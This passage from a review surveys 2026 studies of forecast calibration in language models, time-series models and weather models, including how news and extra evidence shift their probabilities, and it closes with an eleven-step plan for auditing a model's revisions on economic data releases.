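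| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Average forecast | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 0.159 | 0.183 | 33% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 0.250 | 0.343 | 49% | 72% |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 0.192 | 0.270 | 42% | 72% |
| Hermes-3-8B, with news | 0.226 | 0.325 | 48% | 75% |

Both models ranked the events slightly better after reading the news, but their probabilities became much worse. Only 15% of the events happened, and always forecasting 15% would have given a Brier score of 0.127. The models' probabilities were already too high, and the news pushed them higher, perhaps because articles tend to discuss an event that might happen more than the likelier case that nothing changes. Revisions should average zero, but Qwen's averaged 16 percentage points upwards, which an evaluator could have spotted before any question resolved. A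 prompt that stressed base rates, combined with stricter selection of articles, reduced Qwen's calibration error to 0.242, which was still higher than its error without news.

Whether the writer of the evidence knows the outcome also matters. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 resolved questions with four amounts of evidence (November 2026). A language model wrote the evidence twice, once knowing the outcome and once not. With no evidence, the seven models gave the correct answer an average probability of about 52%. The fullest evidence raised this to 69% when its writer knew the outcome, but only to 57% when it didn't.

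A search found explicit giveaways in under 2% of the texts whose writer knew the outcome. The writer may still have selected or strengthened evidence on the correct side without stating the answer. Another possibility, which Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge, is that a writer who doesn't know the outcome simply produces weaker evidence. Their measure, the average probability a model gives the correct answer, shows how far forecasts moved towards the truth but not whether they moved the right distance, because a model can raise it by exaggerating its confidence.

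The same experiment shows why it is risky to compare scores from different questions. Differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in the final Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. The 0.5% figure is imprecise because there were only seven models, but questions were also the main source of variation in the two other collections that Jenkins and Cardei tested.

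Calibration depends on how a model combines evidence, even when the evidence is fixed. *LEAP* compares a model that reads everything at once with a system that asks the model about each item separately, then combines the answers with a prior using Bayes' rule. On the questions used for the calibration tests, the system's calibration error was 0.088, compared with 0.184 for the model that read everything at once (September 2026). Without the step that groups articles repeating the same source, the system's error was 0.158, because it counted the same evidence several times. Without the prior, its error was 0.213, which is worse than reading everything at once.

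For numerical questions, the system's normalised CRPS improved with all five models, but by very different amounts. It fell from 0.259 to 0.258 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.541 to 0.020 with GPT-5.4-mini. A few extremely bad forecasts probably dominated the GPT-5.4-mini comparison.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (April 2026) reports the opposite result for accuracy. Letting the model restate its own probability after each search was more accurate than calculating the update from its likelihoods. The results may differ because the two systems obtained likelihoods differently. In *LEAP*, the model describes the strength of evidence in words, and fixed rules convert those words into numbers.

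Adding a single sentence of information sometimes changes the results. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (May 2026) asked models to continue series of numbers and state five quantiles for future values. When rapid growth was followed by a sudden reversal, models with higher scores on general benchmarks had worse CRPS. These models extended the growth further, which pushed their 90th percentiles far too high. The correlation between general ability and forecast quality was −0.62 in simulated epidemics and +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line before similar drops.

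Merrill and colleagues chose some of their real series, such as 12 hyperinflations, because the trend broke, so any forecaster who expected growth to continue would look bad on those. Their measles data avoid this problem because they include every usable US season from 1928 to 1962. For forecasts twenty weeks ahead, the correlation was −0.50 when the prompt contained only numbers and −0.08 when it also included the fact that they tracked a communicable disease.

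A model can state a relevant fact without accounting for it in its predictive distribution. Telling the models what the data were didn't improve their hyperinflation forecasts, although they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but it still followed the trend, and its medians were about seven million times too high.

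### Overconfidence is common but not universal

Later results on other tasks are mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions with about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material (September 2026). These were questions with known answers, so the figures may not apply to forecasting.

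*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports the opposite error, underconfidence, in four AI agents that forecast the tournament's 104 matches. The outcome each agent thought most likely happened more often than its stated probability implied. Gemini had the smallest calibration error for these top picks but the worst Brier score, because checking only the top pick doesn't measure how an agent divides the remaining probability (July 2026).

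*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes models that were systematically underconfident as scientific evidence accumulated. Rescaling their probabilities fixed most of the miscalibration. When the researchers trained models on some scientific fields and tested them on others, the improvement in calibration carried over, but the improvement in discrimination didn't (October 2026). Evaluators therefore can't assume that one correction, such as widening every interval, will suit every task.

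### Time-series and weather models

Models built for numerical series make it easier to add and remove information. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (*t0*, September 2026) ran the same forecasting model with and without related series whose future values were known, such as planned shop promotions. They measured skill as the percentage reduction in quantile loss compared with repeating last season's values. Over 30 tasks, the extra series raised skill from 36.7 to 43.0. The series cut the loss by 51% for German electricity prices but made forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks, in one case by 15%.

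Meyer and colleagues tested calibration only on forecasts made without the extra series. Across 97 tasks, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles contained 78.4% of outcomes, close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasts. Neither this result nor the gain in skill shows whether the forecasts made with the extra series were calibrated.

The model produces only five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If a user asked for the 1st percentile, the software returned the 10th, and 10.9% of outcomes fell below it. Extending the tails with an exponential curve reduced that share to 1.6%. Evaluators should therefore test the levels that users will request.

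Text can improve numerical forecasts too. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) compares predictions of tropical cyclone intensity with and without forecasters' written comments. Adding the comments improved the score of the 90% wind intervals from 62.3 to 57.3 (lower is better). After an adjustment based on past errors, the intervals that used the comments contained 91.7% of outcomes (November 2026), but coverage fell below 90% for storms that intensified rapidly.

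*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, June 2026) examines three leading weather models, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. Each produces a set of possible forecasts, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the set give a 90% interval. These intervals were usually too narrow, though NeuralGCM's intervals for rain were sometimes too wide.

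The researchers corrected the weather forecasts with an online form of conformal prediction. In its simplest version, each miss widens later intervals by 0.9 of a small step and each hit narrows them by 0.1 of a step, so one miss balances nine hits. The researchers ran a separate correction for each combination of location, variable and number of days ahead. From 2022 to 2024, average coverage almost exactly matched its target, and the CRPS barely changed. The correction uses past outcomes, not new evidence about the coming weather, so it can't show whether a model updates properly.

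Coverage on extreme days improved but stayed below 90%, and the improvement for heavy rain was slight. Asch and colleagues conclude that the models forecast extremes poorly. But they defined extreme days by the observed weather, and even a perfect forecaster's 90% intervals would cover less than 90% of outcomes on those days. In the running example, the correct forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 60% of the highest 5% of outcomes. The same applies to the storms that intensified rapidly. A fairer test would use the days when the model had predicted a high chance of extreme weather.

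The table shows how much of the work each study did.

| Study | Same cases with less and more information? | Calibration check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Between settings, not between searches | Coverage | Revisions of a single forecast |
| Lu and Zhang | Yes | Calibration error | Whether errors depend on what the articles said |
| Jenkins and Cardei | Yes | Brier score only | Stated probabilities against frequencies |
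| Merrill and colleagues | Yes, with the data named or unnamed | Pinball loss at each quantile | Size and direction of revisions |
| Meyer and colleagues | Yes, for scores | Coverage without the extra series | Coverage with the extra series |
| Asch and colleagues | No | Coverage before and after correction | Revisions as the forecast day approaches |

### Asking a language model for a distribution

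An evaluator can ask a language model to state a distribution or build one from the model's repeated answers, and the two methods can give very different results. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (October 2026) tests both with Llama 3.3 70B on choices among 300 airports. The model's answers concentrated on very few airports when it was asked repeatedly for one destination, but it spread its probability much more widely when asked for the whole distribution. Repeated answers may show which option a model would pick but little about its uncertainty.

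In *BehaviorBench* (June 2026), distributions that models stated directly also tended to match human behaviour better than distributions built from repeated answers. Both studies concern people's choices, not future quantities. Sampling can still be useful for forecasts. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (July 2026), where each method produced ten samples, the three language models had a better average CRPS than three specialised time-series models.

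*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. A model that rounds this way can't express a small revision. Asking for several possible answers, each with a probability, reduced calibration error.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (March 2026) describes a third method, in which small models estimate quantiles from a language model's internal activity instead of asking it for a forecast. The small models predict what the language model would produce if sampled many times, so they save computation but reproduce any miscalibration. They also require access to the language model's internals.

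For an audit, asking the model to state quantiles is the most practical choice. Stated quantiles cover the tails of the distribution without hundreds of runs, and the prompt can specify the probability for each quantile, which helped both models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested this way.

### An audit plan

Economic data releases suit a calibration audit because new evidence arrives often and the outcomes are published on fixed dates. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official release (August 2026). They collected single values rather than distributions, so their data can't be used to check the models' calibration. The following plan uses a similar design but collects distributions.

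1. Fix the questions, forecast times and main checks in advance. Detecting 85% coverage instead of 90% takes about 315 independent outcomes, and hourly forecasts of one release count as one outcome.
2. Before showing the new evidence, ask for the 1st, 5th, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. State the units and explain what each percentile means.
3. Show the evidence and ask for the same percentiles in the same words. If the model will see its earlier forecast in real use, include it in the test.
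4. On a random share of cases, repeat the request with no new evidence, and on another share add an irrelevant document. These cases show how much forecasts move because of the repeated request or the extra text.
5. Run some cases several times to measure random variation, but score the single answer that a user would have received.
6. Log the model version, the full prompt, both sets of percentiles, every search and document with its date, and any unusable reply. When the outcome arrives, record the first published figure and its release time.
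7. Check the revisions before the outcomes arrive. Choose two or three thresholds, such as 3.0% inflation, and work out the stated probability below each one. Revisions to these probabilities should average zero, and their squared size should match the fall in uncertainty, after allowing for the random variation from step 5.
8. Once outcomes arrive, count how many fall between neighbouring percentiles. From lowest to highest, the ten groups should hold 1%, 4%, 5%, 15%, 25%, 25%, 15%, 5%, 4% and 1% of them. Do this for the forecasts before and after the evidence.
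9. Compare the two forecasts' pinball losses case by case, with separate results for the 1st, 5th, 95th and 99th percentiles.
10. Test whether the evidence predicts where outcomes fall in the revised distribution. Use features chosen in step 1, such as whether the report was higher than expected, how many independent sources it cited and how far the model moved.
11. Keep new questions aside for testing any correction, and restart the audit when the model, prompt or search tool changes. If the audit runs continuously, use betting totals so that repeated looks don't cause false alarms.
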